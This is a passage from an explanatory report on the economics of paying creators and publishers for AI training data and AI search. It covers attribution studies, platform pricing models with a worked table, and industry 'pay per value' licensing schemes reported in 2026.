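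Zhang and colleagues prove, however, that in their basic model a platform maximizes profit by paying only a fixed fee, no matter how accurately contributions are measured. Musicians want extra money to accept the uncertain income from royalties, and the platform gets nothing in return because the catalogs already exist. The model includes royalties only after the researchers add a separate goal, that pay should follow contribution. *Computational Copyright* (2023) supports this goal, arguing that one-time licences lack the recurring, proportional payments that have stabilized digital music.

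Zhang and colleagues tested how informative current measurements are by fine-tuning a music generator on the catalogs of 22 artists. They retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalog each time, and compared the effect on 200 generated pieces with estimates from two fast attribution methods. At a risk aversion of 2, neither method was accurate enough to justify royalties for any artist. Higher scores went with lower true contributions for six artists under one method and three under the other. Royalties were also not justified for any artist in a second test, which used melodies and chords from 100 artists and two other methods. The researchers estimate that the signal-to-noise ratio would have to be 25 to 40 times higher to recover half of what is lost to inaccurate measurement.

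The two methods in the first test ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed by a factor of roughly 1,000. If that factor were the same for every artist, it would not affect how the platform divided a fixed sum, but it would change the payments under a contract that paid a set amount per point.

Some of the apparent inaccuracy may come from the reference values. They are leave-one-out values, so two artists with similar styles can both appear to contribute little. They also seem to rely on one retrained model per catalog, which would mix the true contributions with random differences between training runs. Even so, the results are a good reason not to base a musician's whole income on current attribution scores.

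### How payments change the market

The formulas so far treat the revenue as given, but payments can change what a platform sells. In the model by Luo and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its equal shares, one platform sells work by two creators alongside AI content based on both. Creators who leave take their training data with them, and the AI content brings in no revenue without that data.

If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough to prevent that creator from leaving. If it does pay, the weaker creator can live on the data payments, so the platform can raise the price of human work and steer customers to the AI. The following figures come from applying the paper's formulas to the numbers in one of its illustrations, where creators get 30% of revenue:

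| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy AI content | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Price of human work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI content | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.037 | 0.090 |

Both creators earn more when the platform pays for data, although they sell less of their own work. Customers are worse off because human work costs more. The platform's profit falls from 0.43 to 0.39, so in this example it would pay for data only if the law required it.

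This result depends on the platform having to charge the same price for both creators' work, and on customers needing no effort to get exactly what they want from the AI. If prompting takes enough effort, the weaker creator keeps some customers. The result also depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. A platform with permanent rights to old work has less reason to protect creators' sales, whether or not it pays for data.

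Luo and colleagues also consider dividing the data payments according to each creator's contribution to AI quality. If both creators' data are equally useful relative to the quality of their work, this only moves money from the weaker creator to the stronger one. With the numbers above, the weaker creator earns too little to stay only if their data account for less than about 6% of AI quality. Luo and colleagues don't work out what the platform would do in that case.

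The weaker creator risks being driven out because the quality weights measure only part of what each creator contributes. In the model, each creator's data also make it easier for customers to get what they want from the AI, and the weights leave this out. At the prices the platform chooses, the AI earns nothing if either creator's data are missing. The two creators are therefore complementary, like documents E and F in the library example. The Shapley value would split the AI revenue equally between them, so the weaker creator's risk is not really an argument against it.

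Compensation can also increase the amount of human work. Chaimanowong (2026), *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models creators who can make something themselves at a cost or generate it with AI for free. The AI produces too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. If the platform pays some creators extra, it gets more valuable human work and earns a higher profit, without having to detect which content is AI-made. The two papers' results differ mainly because the payments reward different things. Luo and colleagues' creators can collect data payments without selling anything, while Chaimanowong's payments encourage people to make new work. Chaimanowong also warns that paying for training data by volume could lead creators to submit AI-generated material in bulk.

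### Schemes that promise to pay for contribution

Some companies say they already pay for value rather than for crawls or citations. ProRata, which runs an attribution system for AI search, gives half of its revenue to its sources, so β is 50%. But Ye and Yoganarasimhan noted in July 2026 that its method of scoring sources was proprietary and that the details were not public, so a publisher can't check how ProRata calculated the publisher's share.

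The trade press calls a broader group of deals "pay per value" or "pay by demonstrated value". In Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive describes payments that depend on how much an article contributed to an answer and how much the query was worth. This is essentially Ye and Yoganarasimhan's one-query formula. But the pricing factors Digiday lists include how often answers cite a publisher, whether they send readers to its site, and how timely and relevant the content is. A company can record all of these without testing the answer with the article removed, so "value" in such a deal could mean a more elaborate counting rule.

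Microsoft has been working on this kind of pricing with publishers in a pilot of its content marketplace. Nikhil Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, told Digiday that the pricing was still "extremely complex" and had to become simpler, partly because buyers need to know in advance what they will pay. The RSL Collective, a licensing group, hired a pricing economist to work on the same problem. TollBit, another marketplace, lets publishers vary their prices by page, keyword or time since publication. These asking prices reflect what a seller hopes an article is worth rather than what it added to an answer.

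More of these schemes appeared in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reported that Google had been quietly expanding such a programme and that some critics were sceptical. In November, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

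Most of the large sums still come from negotiated deals. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, reports that direct deals pay up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. At a tenth of a cent per page, a publisher would need 50 billion paid page requests to earn $50 million.

These deals may be slowing, though. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, Pachal (2026) wrote in October that AI companies were starting to pay when content appeared in answers, but that how to measure its value was "still an open question". Pachal also argues that they should pay a fee for the whole library behind the answers. The formulas for retrieved documents don't include such a fee, because they assign zero value to pages that the search system could have used but didn't retrieve.
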